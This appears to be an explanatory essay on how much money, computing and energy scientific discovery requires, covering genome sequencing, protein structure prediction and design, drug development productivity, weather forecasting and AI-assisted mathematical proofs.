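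In January 2008 the centres that NHGRI funds switched to a new generation of machines. The machines fix millions of DNA fragments to a surface, supply bases to all of them together, and photograph the surface to see which fragments have added a base. They read only 75 to 150 bases per fragment, so laboratories had to cover each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six. At 100 bases per reading, one genome took about 900 million readings, compared with some 33 million by the old method. The new method was still far cheaper, because one dose of chemicals and one set of photographs served every fragment. NHGRI's figures show costs falling much faster than Moore's law from that month. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives about a 1,400-fold improvement over 21 years, less than a hundredth of the improvement in sequencing.

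The American company Ultima Genomics makes the machine behind the $60 price. The machine spreads the fragments over a silicon wafer that spins beneath fixed cameras. One wafer holds up to 20 billion readable fragments, about 200 million times as many as the 96-tube machines read at once, and a run takes less than a day. Ultima's price per genome was $100 in 2022. It fell to $80 (Ultima Genomics, 2025) and then to $60 in October, when the company launched a doubling of output (Ultima Genomics, 2026).

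The price of a genome does not include the full cost of this progress. NHGRI leaves technology development out of its figures, and the biotechnology magazine GEN reported that Ultima had raised almost $600 million by the time it announced its first machine. Ultima also benefited from the chip industry, which had already learned to make large, flat silicon wafers cheaply.

### More genomes and more data

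Laboratories responded to lower prices by sequencing far more DNA, another case of the rebound effect. In 2023 UK Biobank, a long-term study of volunteers' health, finished sequencing the genomes of almost 500,000 people for about £200 million. That is less than the roughly $300 million the Human Genome Project spent on its first draft of one genome. Ultima estimates that a single machine can now sequence more than 60,000 genomes a year, according to CLP Magazine.

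Data storage grew too. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery* (2016), the data at the European Bioinformatics Institute, one of the main public archives, was doubling about every 12 months. Ten years of such growth would multiply the data about a thousandfold.

Storing the data takes little electricity, however. UK Biobank's genomes occupy nearly 30 petabytes, or 30 million gigabytes, which would fit on about 1,500 large hard drives. At 7 watts each, the drives would use about 90,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as nine American homes. Backup copies, cooling and analysis add to this, but CERN uses more than 10,000 times as much electricity as the drives would.

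Many discoveries do need the extra genomes. If one person in 10,000 carries a particular genetic variant, a study of 5,000 people will probably include one carrier or none, which is too few to link the variant to a disease. A study of 500,000 will include about 50. Unlike in Rescher's electroscope example, cheaply repeating the same measurement makes new discoveries possible here, as a new instrument would. Researchers are already applying this approach to other measurements. In October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a project to profile immune cells in 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples.

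### Predicting the shape of a protein

Genes mostly contain instructions for making proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. Each chain usually folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. To find this shape by experiment, researchers often grow the protein into a crystal and measure how it scatters X-rays, or freeze the protein and photograph it with an electron microscope. This can take months or years. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, uses an average cost of about $100,000 per structure when it estimates the archive's value.

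AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. For a protein of 384 amino acids, the neural network takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Including the initial search for similar proteins, a prediction typically costs less than a dollar. DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Determining all of these structures by experiment, at $100,000 each, would cost $20 trillion.

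Predictions cannot always replace experiments. AlphaFold gave confident predictions for the positions of only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many of the others lie in regions with no fixed shape. It also predicts one shape at a time, but many proteins change shape as they work. Researchers still add well over 10,000 experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank every year.

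AlphaFold could not have learned to predict protein structures without the earlier experiments that determined them. The archive of experimental structures opened in 1971 with seven entries and held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained the system. At $100,000 each, they cost about $17 billion to determine, most of it public money. The final training run took 64 specialized chips about 11 days. At 450 watts per chip, it used about 7,600 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in a year, although DeepMind's earlier experiments used more.

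Spreading the $17 billion over 200 million predictions adds $85 to the cost of each, so a prediction would still cost less than a thousandth as much as an experiment. This calculation includes the full cost of structures that biologists wanted anyway, but leaves out the cost of other data that AlphaFold needs. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. AlphaFold searches for such pairs by comparing the sequences of related proteins from many species, most of which came from cheap DNA sequencing. A field without a comparable archive can't get the same saving from computing alone.

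### Designing new proteins

Researchers now also use AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature. A common goal is a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. Researchers then have to make the designed proteins and test whether they bind.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general-purpose language models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of proteins meant to bind five targets, and specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19%, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out. The two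 rates come from different targets, so they do not fairly rank the models. GPT-6 did much better at the easier task of redesigning parts of existing antibodies, where about two thirds of the new versions still bound.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models ran specialized design software without human help. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 (27%) bound their targets. Even among the designs Claude ranked first for each target, only 49% bound. Early projects in this field had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, so prediction has greatly reduced the number of tests, but some are still necessary.

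The same experiment gives a small example of diminishing returns to computing. When Claude Mythos Preview worked on 14 targets at once, it had a budget of $50,000 for graphics processors, or about $120 for each design it delivered, and 26.7% of the designs bound. Working on one target at a time, it had $10,000 per target, or about $330 per design, and 35.1% bound. Almost three times the computing budget per design raised the success rate by less than a third. The extra computing may still be worthwhile if testing a design costs more than computing it.

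AI can also lead to more experiments. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory's search for a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The search cut the cost by 40%, but *Scientific American* reports that it took more than 36,000 tests in two months.

### Eroom's law

A drug that binds a protein must also reach the right tissue, help patients and be reasonably safe, and companies can establish this only by testing it in people. They mainly test safety in phase I trials, look for signs that the drug works in phase II, and test it in larger groups in phase III.

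*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Scannell and colleagues called this pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total decline at about a hundredfold, while research tools such as DNA sequencing improved at least as fast as computer chips.

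Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* also discusses. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would sell badly if every Beatles song were free and nobody tired of them, and new drugs face similar competition because old ones stay effective and become cheap when their patents expire. Second, regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal and rarely relaxed the rules later. Third, companies tended to add staff and money in the hope of beating their rivals. Fourth, companies put too much faith in basic biology and in testing huge numbers of molecules.

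Effective older drugs can make trials of new ones much larger. Suppose 10% of patients with a disease die, and a drug cuts this to 5%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 430 patients in each group to detect the difference. To detect a further cut from 5% to 4% with a later drug, a trial needs about 6,700 in each group. Discovery does need more resources in this case, and cheaper laboratory work does not reduce the number of patients required.

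Cheaper laboratory tests help little if they predict poorly what will happen in people. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 molecules would make good drugs, and a test passes 8 of them but also passes 5% of the rest. About 58 molecules pass, of which one in seven is good. If the test instead passes 10% of the bad molecules, only one in 13 is good. Testing ten times as many molecules produces more candidates, but the same proportion of them will fail in trials.

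Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, concluded that a small loss in a test's ability to predict human results could cancel a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in the number of molecules tested. They also suggested that the tests might have become worse because those that predict human results well lead to good drugs, which give companies less reason to keep working on the same diseases. Companies are left with diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the available tests predict poorly.

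This is more specific than the common explanation that drug companies have already made the easiest discoveries. Scannell and Bosley object that people often judge how hard the remaining discoveries are by how much research costs, which makes the explanation circular. They add that earlier discoveries may only look easy in hindsight.

Rising wages also contribute. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* refers to the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which labour-intensive services become more expensive because they must match wages in industries where productivity is rising. But American wages only roughly tripled after inflation between 1950 and 2010, so they explain little of a hundredfold increase.

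### What the money pays for

Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug vary widely. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two of them. One, based on public data from mostly small and medium-sized companies, gives a median of $985 million. The other, based on confidential data from large companies, gives an average of about $2.8 billion.

Both include the cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At 10.5% a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* puts the cost of capital at 33 to 51% of the total. This part of the cost uses no energy or material, and it would shrink if trials or approvals were faster.

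Failures account for much of the rest. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, only about 10% of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market, and about 75% of the cost of a new drug comes from failures. Trial spending goes largely to doctors, nurses, data managers and hospitals. Larger trials need more supplies, travel and hospital care, so each new drug probably takes more physical resources than it used to. But the hundredfold rise in cost is weak evidence of how much more, and it doesn't suggest that resource use also rose a hundredfold.

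Counting approved drugs also misses part of what the research achieved. A modern trial provides stronger evidence than most trials of the 1950s, and a failed trial can show that a theory of a disease is wrong. But research productivity also fell when Bloom and colleagues measured it in years of life saved.

### A change after 2010

Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010 and partly reversed. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Research spending also rose, so approvals per dollar rose by less. *Cancer medicines* dates the reversal to the 1990s, when companies began to develop drugs aimed at specific molecules in cancer cells, but Scannell's figures for the whole industry show the decline continuing for another decade or more.

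Part of the recovery came from a change in what companies develop. About half of the new drugs approved in 2024 were for rare diseases, for which regulators often accept smaller trials. Ringel and colleagues also credited better information about the causes of disease and companies abandoning weak projects sooner.

Genome sequencing probably helped drug development. If people who inherit a less active version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent or treat it. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as drugs without it. The fall in sequencing costs may therefore have made drug development more productive, but only after researchers had sequenced enough people and companies had spent years on trials.

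### AI-designed drugs in trials

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the trials of drugs that AI had helped discover. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded in phase I, well above the usual rate. In phase II, where companies first test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average. AI may therefore already be good at designing molecules that people can safely take, but ten drugs are too few to show whether it is better than usual at choosing ones that work.

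One of the best-known AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The work before safety testing took about 18 months. In a phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could on average breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Human trials had taken more than three years by then, and larger ones were still needed.

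The psoriasis drug zasocitinib went further, succeeding in phase III trials, the Japanese company Takeda reported in December 2025. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition.

*The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs* attributes 50 to 58% of drug research costs to the development stage, which consists mainly of trials, so faster design would save at most half even if it made laboratory work free. Doubling the share of drugs that succeed in trials would save about as much, because companies would need half as many candidates for each approval.

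## Weather forecasting and the growth of scientific computing

Weather forecasting has used computers for about as long as they have existed, and forecasters can check every prediction against what happened. Forecasts have improved steadily for decades while the computers that produce them became millions of times faster. AI models now match or beat many of these forecasts with far less computing.

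### How a computer forecasts the weather

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The computer divides the atmosphere into cells and gives each one a temperature, humidity, pressure and wind. It then uses the laws of physics to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation from the new state. The main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has about 900 million cells, each 9 kilometres wide. Each step covers 7.5 minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

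Smaller cells can represent mountains and storms better, but they are expensive. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many of them. The time steps have to become shorter too. In the simplest methods, each cell's next state depends only on its immediate neighbours, so nothing may cross more than about one cell per step. If Δx is the cell width and v the speed of the fastest wind or wave, the time step Δt must satisfy

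Δt ≤ Δx/v

Halving Δx therefore doubles the number of steps, and the whole forecast takes 8 × 2 = 16 times the compute. Cells a tenth as wide would take 10,000 times the compute.

Better methods reduce the computation needed, but forecasts with smaller cells still need shorter time steps to stay accurate. Pressure waves travel at about 340 metres per second and cross a 9-kilometre cell in 26 seconds, which is the longest time step the simplest methods would allow. ECMWF's algorithms remain stable with steps 17 times longer.

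### A day of skill per decade

Forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade. According to *Progress and Prospects in Weather and Climate Modelling* (2020), a seven-day forecast had become as accurate as a five-day forecast was twenty years earlier.

ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting* describes the growth in computing over a similar period. The centre's first supercomputer, installed in 1978, ran forecasts at about 50 million operations a second. Its present one, from 2022, runs them at 1.4 quadrillion, 28 million times as fast. Computing speed has therefore grown about 50-fold for each extra day of forecast.

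Electricity use grew far more slowly. *Past, present, and future of HPC at ECMWF* (Hawkins, 2025) reports a 32-fold rise, from 140 kilowatts to 4.5 megawatts. ECMWF gives 288 kilowatts for the first machine, which would make the rise about 16-fold. On either figure, electricity use only roughly doubled with each extra day of forecast, because the energy per operation fell so quickly. The computer now uses about 40 million kilowatt-hours a year, a thirtieth of what CERN uses when the LHC runs. Hawkins projects demand of 120 to 400 megawatts by 2075, which would continue the doubling every decade or so.

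Forecasters used much of the extra computing power to model the atmosphere in finer detail. Between 1979 and 2016, ECMWF narrowed its grid cells from 210 kilometres to 9 and increased the number of layers from 15 to 137. With proportionally shorter time steps, these changes alone would take about 116,000 times as much computation. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020) adds that modellers also simulated more physical processes. Forecasters now also run many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the outcome is.

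Forecasters need these collections of forecasts, called ensembles, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting state grow. If errors double every two days, forecasters must reduce the starting error by about 30% to make a forecast useful for one more day, and by about 30% of what remains to gain another. Each extra day requires the same percentage reduction in error, which helps explain why returns to resources look logarithmic.

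Chaos also limits how much forecasts can improve. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at the smallest scales grow fastest, so removing ever smaller errors extends forecasts by less and less. A computer of any size probably could not produce detailed forecasts much beyond two or three weeks ahead.

Longer forecasts have already been harder to improve. Gros found that the accuracy of one-day forecasts doubled about every ten years, while that of seven-day forecasts took about 40 years to double. If computing power doubles every 18 months, doubling accuracy corresponds to 100 times the compute for one-day forecasts and 100 million times for seven-day forecasts. These figures are rough because Gros used the general pace of chip progress, not the records of particular forecasting centres.

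### Returns to computing in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso looked for the same pattern in weather forecasting, chess, Go, protein folding and oil exploration. They collected historical records of performance and computing power, then estimated how much performance changed with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation in performance that compute accounts for |
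| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, steady gains took exponentially more compute. The average error in three-day US temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The forecasters' computing power grew by about 51% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years.

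These percentages probably overstate what computing contributed by itself. Satellites, algorithms and scientific understanding improved over the same decades, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Thompson and colleagues reply that forecasting agencies test whether a longer calculation improves a forecast before they pay for a faster computer. Such tests show that more compute helps, but not that it produced 94% of the improvement. In chess, an experiment cited in the study found that a modern program could play at world-champion level on a 1994 personal computer. The protein-folding result is based on only five systems.

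The logarithmic law cannot hold indefinitely either. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the forecast error by 0.33 °F, about nine more increases would reduce the error to zero, which is impossible because the atmosphere is chaotic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which ten times the compute cuts the three-day error by about 8% instead of by a fixed amount. It fits almost as well, so the data do not establish which law is right.

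Climate models, which simulate average conditions over decades, have improved more with added computing power. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, compared 159 models from five generations and found that error fell by 13.5% for each doubling of compute. At that rate, halving the error of the latest generation they studied would take about 28 times its compute. The error in surface temperature fell 2.7-fold, but the error in rain and snow fell by only 7%. Better science also contributed to these gains, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of faster computers.

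### The largest scientific computers

The largest research supercomputers now draw as much electricity as a small city. The table uses the June list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who rank machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. TOP500 (2026) reports that the top ten did not change in the November list.

| Computer | Installed | Speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Billion operations per joule |
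| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine, China | 2025 | 2.20 | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan, United States | 2024 | 1.81 | 29.7 | 61 |
| Frontier, United States | 2021 | 1.35 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora, United States | 2023 | 1.01 | 38.7 | 26 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 2025 | 1.00 | 15.8 | 63 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 2020 | 0.44 | 29.9 | 15 |

Running all year at this power, LineShine would use about 0.37 TWh, nearly a third of CERN's consumption. But newer machines do not always need more power. JUPITER is more than twice as fast as Fugaku and draws about half the power.

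Simulations use only a small part of the speed in the table. TOP500 lists LineShine at 0.022 exaflops, or 1% of its headline speed, on a second test that more closely resembles physical simulation. ECMWF's computer runs forecasts at about 5% of its theoretical peak. Processors spend much of their time waiting for data, and Colfescu and colleagues note that moving data can take 10 to 100 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Better software and chip designs could therefore save energy without making any calculation less detailed.

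### Forecasts without the equations

An AI weather model uses a neural network instead of solving the equations of physics at each step. Developers train the network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps instead of ECMWF's 1,920.

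ECMWF began running an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its physical ensemble on 1 July 2025. The AI ensemble is up to 20% more accurate on many measures, including surface temperature. ECMWF (2025) says the AI ensemble produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physical one and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

Some of this advantage in accuracy disappears when forecasters correct both systems for their usual errors, as national weather services often do. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that this correction greatly reduced the differences between the systems. Most of the remaining differences were at short range, where the physical model was better.

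In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI model. A 16-day forecast takes about 0.3% of the computing that the physical model needs, according to NOAA (2025). The AI model predicts the paths of tropical storms better than the physical model, but their strength somewhat worse. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports smaller savings for NOAA's AI ensemble, which needs 9% of the computing of its physical counterpart for comparable accuracy.

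Part of the saving comes from producing less detail. ECMWF's AI ensemble has cells 31 kilometres wide, compared with 9 kilometres for the physical ensemble. A physical model with 31-kilometre cells and proportionally longer time steps would need about a fortieth of the compute, even with the same number of layers. Coarser cells could therefore account for all but a factor of about 25 of the thousandfold saving. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) also attributes much of the difference between AI and physical models to coarser cells and longer steps.

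The saving is still real. A physical model with such coarse cells would be less accurate than the 9-kilometre one, while the AI ensemble is more accurate on many measures. The AI ensemble can forecast next week's temperature with fewer resources, though it may not replace the physical forecast for someone who needs to know the wind in a particular valley.

### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is strong evidence that AI can make forecasts more accurate as well as cheaper. Semafor's *Google weather AI's 'gobsmacking' hurricane forecasts* (2025) reports that it was the best of 11 models in 2025, while the US National Weather Service's physical model, which runs on a supercomputer, came last. The DeepMind model also helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

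The model led again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported in September that the model had predicted storm paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Google DeepMind (2026) compares this to about a decade of normal progress. At ECMWF, a decade of progress had come with a roughly 50-fold increase in compute.

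### Adding the energy used in training

The energy savings that ECMWF and NOAA report cover only running a finished model, and training one takes much more energy. Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of the energy that AI weather models use to make forecasts, so they estimated it from the hardware and running times. They put a five-day forecast by GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, at about 0.001 kilowatt-hours, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

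The next table gives their estimates for training three models. The last column spreads this energy over one year of four forecasts a day.

| Model | Energy for training | Training energy per forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keisler's model (2022) | 37 kWh | 0.03 kWh |
| GraphCast | 2,900 kWh | 2 kWh |
| Pangu-Weather | 62,000 kWh | 42 kWh |

Training accounts for more than 99% of the energy in all three cases. For GraphCast, including training raises the energy per forecast almost two thousandfold. Using the model for longer, or running it more often, would reduce the training energy per forecast.

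Training GraphCast and Pangu-Weather took little electricity compared with physical forecasting. ECMWF's computer uses as much electricity in about 40 minutes as GraphCast's training did, and as much in about 14 hours as Pangu-Weather's did. These estimates leave out earlier experiments with other designs. But even if DeepMind used 100 times as much energy on such experiments as on GraphCast's final training, the total would equal less than three days of electricity for ECMWF's computer.

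*Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) uses published figures to compare the energy use of AI models and a physical model for low-resolution forecasts. Over one year of use, including training, the AI models needed 21 to 1,273 times less energy. The wide range makes any single figure unreliable, but even the lowest estimate is a reduction of about 95%.

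### Inherited data

Most AI weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. To make one, researchers run a physical model over past decades and repeatedly correct it with observations from the time. The model estimates what nobody measured, which gives the AI a complete record. GraphCast, for example, used 39 years of ECMWF's reanalysis. The training figures above exclude the energy ECMWF used to produce it.

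Weather observations cost far more than the computing. Thompson and colleagues list the sources of data as more than 10,000 weather stations on land, 7,000 ships, 3,000 aircraft, 30 weather satellites and 200 research satellites. The latest series of four American geostationary weather satellites cost more than $10 billion, including ground systems and operation.

Whether to count the resources behind this data as part of AI forecasting depends on what it is being compared with. Switching from physical forecasts to AI adds little to those resources, because physical forecasts need the same satellites and researchers had already made the reanalysis for other purposes. But a civilization that had never built the satellites or the physical models could not have trained today's AI models with a few thousand kilowatt-hours. The low energy use of AI forecasts depends on resources used earlier,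 much as it does for AlphaFold's predictions.

AI forecasting also needs fresh observations for every forecast because the weather changes daily, a continuing demand that protein prediction mostly avoids. ECMWF's AI ensemble still needs the centre's physical model to turn those observations into a complete starting state, so the centre must keep running that model. *Data-driven weather forecasting* (Clare, 2026) describes an experimental ECMWF system that learns directly from observations. If it works well enough, daily forecasting could stop using the physical model, though it would still need satellites.

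### Using the savings

*Diffusion-LAM* (2025) points out that weather services could use the computing they save to run larger ensembles, which would be another rebound effect. The extra forecasts could help identify rare events. If a dangerous storm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of forming, an ensemble of 51 forecasts will usually miss it, while 50,000 forecasts would include about 50 examples. ECMWF is planning a new supercomputer for 2027 that will run physical models and both train and run AI models.

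AI has less scope to replace physical simulation in climate research, because climate research has to describe conditions that past weather does not include. Colfescu and colleagues report that AI has made slower progress in this field. In one experiment, replacing the atmosphere in a European climate model with an AI version cut the computing by about half, far less than the savings in weather forecasting. Researchers are also making physical climate models more detailed. A model with cells about a kilometre wide needs an estimated 10,300 kilowatt-hours to simulate one year, 20 to 1,500 times as much as the 13 earlier models with measured energy use.

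## Mathematics

Mathematicians need no instruments, so their field is a good test of whether discovery requires more material and energy. For most of its history, mathematics used almost none. Since the 1970s, however, some proofs have depended on long computer calculations. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems, one of them at a cost of millions of dollars.

### Proofs by computer

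In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and ruled them all out with about 1,200 hours of computer time. If the mainframe drew 20 to 100 kilowatts, a plausible range for the period, it used 24,000 to 120,000 kilowatt-hours.

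In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues found a proof of the four color theorem with only 633 arrangements. An ordinary workstation could check them in a few hours, using about one kilowatt-hour. Computers had become far more efficient, and the proof was better. But Robertson's group already knew from Appel and Haken's work that the theorem was true and that this kind of proof would work.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem took a much larger calculation. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Symmetry and other shortcuts reduced these to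 just under a trillion cases, which 800 processor cores checked in about two days.

The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, which would fit on ten large hard drives. At 10 to 25 watts per core, the calculation used about 400 to 1,000 kilowatt-hours, no more than an average American home uses in five weeks. The calculation was much larger than Appel and Haken's but probably used far less electricity.

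### Published costs of the AI proofs

AI systems search for proofs by generating text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. In August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten long-standing problems. The tokens needed to produce these results would cost about $2,000 in total at the public rates for its Sol model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That is about $200 per problem, not counting failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI also tried other major problems unsuccessfully and did not disclose what those attempts cost.

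The most detailed record is for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and that the solution came 88 hours after the first agents started. They produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, as much text as a million books. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

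Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a similar singularity in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. They count 372 problems with results, 63% of them fully solved, out of about 4,000 the model attempted. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost including failures was $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372.

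Failed attempts at a proof can still produce knowledge. Anthropic reports that its model Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function while trying, unsuccessfully, to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A result's importance seems to be a poor guide to its cost. Leech and colleagues judge that at least three of the October results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. However, one of the most important, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, probably cost much more than average, and OpenAI did not obtain it by the standard procedure.

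### Estimates for the other proofs

The Riemann hypothesis (1859) concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that the work took months of repeated guidance by experts. The compute, cost and energy used in the search do not seem to be public.

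Four days later OpenAI released two major results in optimization, the study of finding the best solution under constraints. One is an algorithm for linear programming, in which the constraints and the goal are linear, as in many scheduling problems. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm needs does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture about polytopes, which generalize polygons and cubes to higher dimensions. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed to get from any corner of a polytope to any other is at most a polynomial in its number of dimensions and flat sides. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, writes that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing time the disproof took, and there seems to be no figure for the algorithm either.

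Electricity use has to be estimated for all of these searches. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a ChatGPT answer of 500 tokens used about 0.3 watt-hours, or about 2 joules per token. Newer and larger models may well use more, so this is a low estimate. For a high estimate, we can assume that the whole cost of a search went on renting processors at $3 an hour, each drawing 1.2 kilowatts including cooling. That works out to 0.4 kilowatt-hours per dollar.

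| Result | Published figure for the search | Estimated electricity (kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten problems, August | about $2,000 in total | up to 800 |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 130 billion tokens, "millions of dollars" | 72,000 to 4 million |
| Average October result | three hours of ChatGPT Pro | 0.6 to 400 |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | none | 100 to 100 million |
| Each optimization result, November | none | 0.6 to 4 million |

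The high figure for Navier–Stokes is based on an assumed cost of $10 million. For the optimization results, the low figure corresponds to a cheap October result and the high figure to another effort on the scale of Navier–Stokes.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the low figure covers only writing the final code once, at ten tokens per line. The high figure assumes that Claude worked for 90 days at the pace and price of the Navier–Stokes effort, which would have cost about $250 million. Nothing suggests that the search was that large, but even a search of that size would have used only about as much electricity as CERN uses in a month. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI turning the whole solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

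Frontier mathematics has therefore come to require a lot of computing, but the amount varies widely between results. The Navier–Stokes result cost at least a thousand times as much as a typical October result, but still far less than a large collider or telescope.

### The cost of training

These figures leave out the cost of training the models. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $500 million to train. Dividing that among 372 mathematical results adds $1.3 million to each, far more than the cost of the search. But companies also sell such models for programming, writing and other uses. If mathematics accounts for 1% of their use, its share of the training cost is about $13,000 per result.

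The models also depend on mathematics that people had already done. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof's code also builds on Mathlib, a shared library of more than 8,000 files of mathematics in Lean. Universities paid for much of this work through salaries, so the human labour behind the proof cost much more than the electricity.

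### Searching and checking

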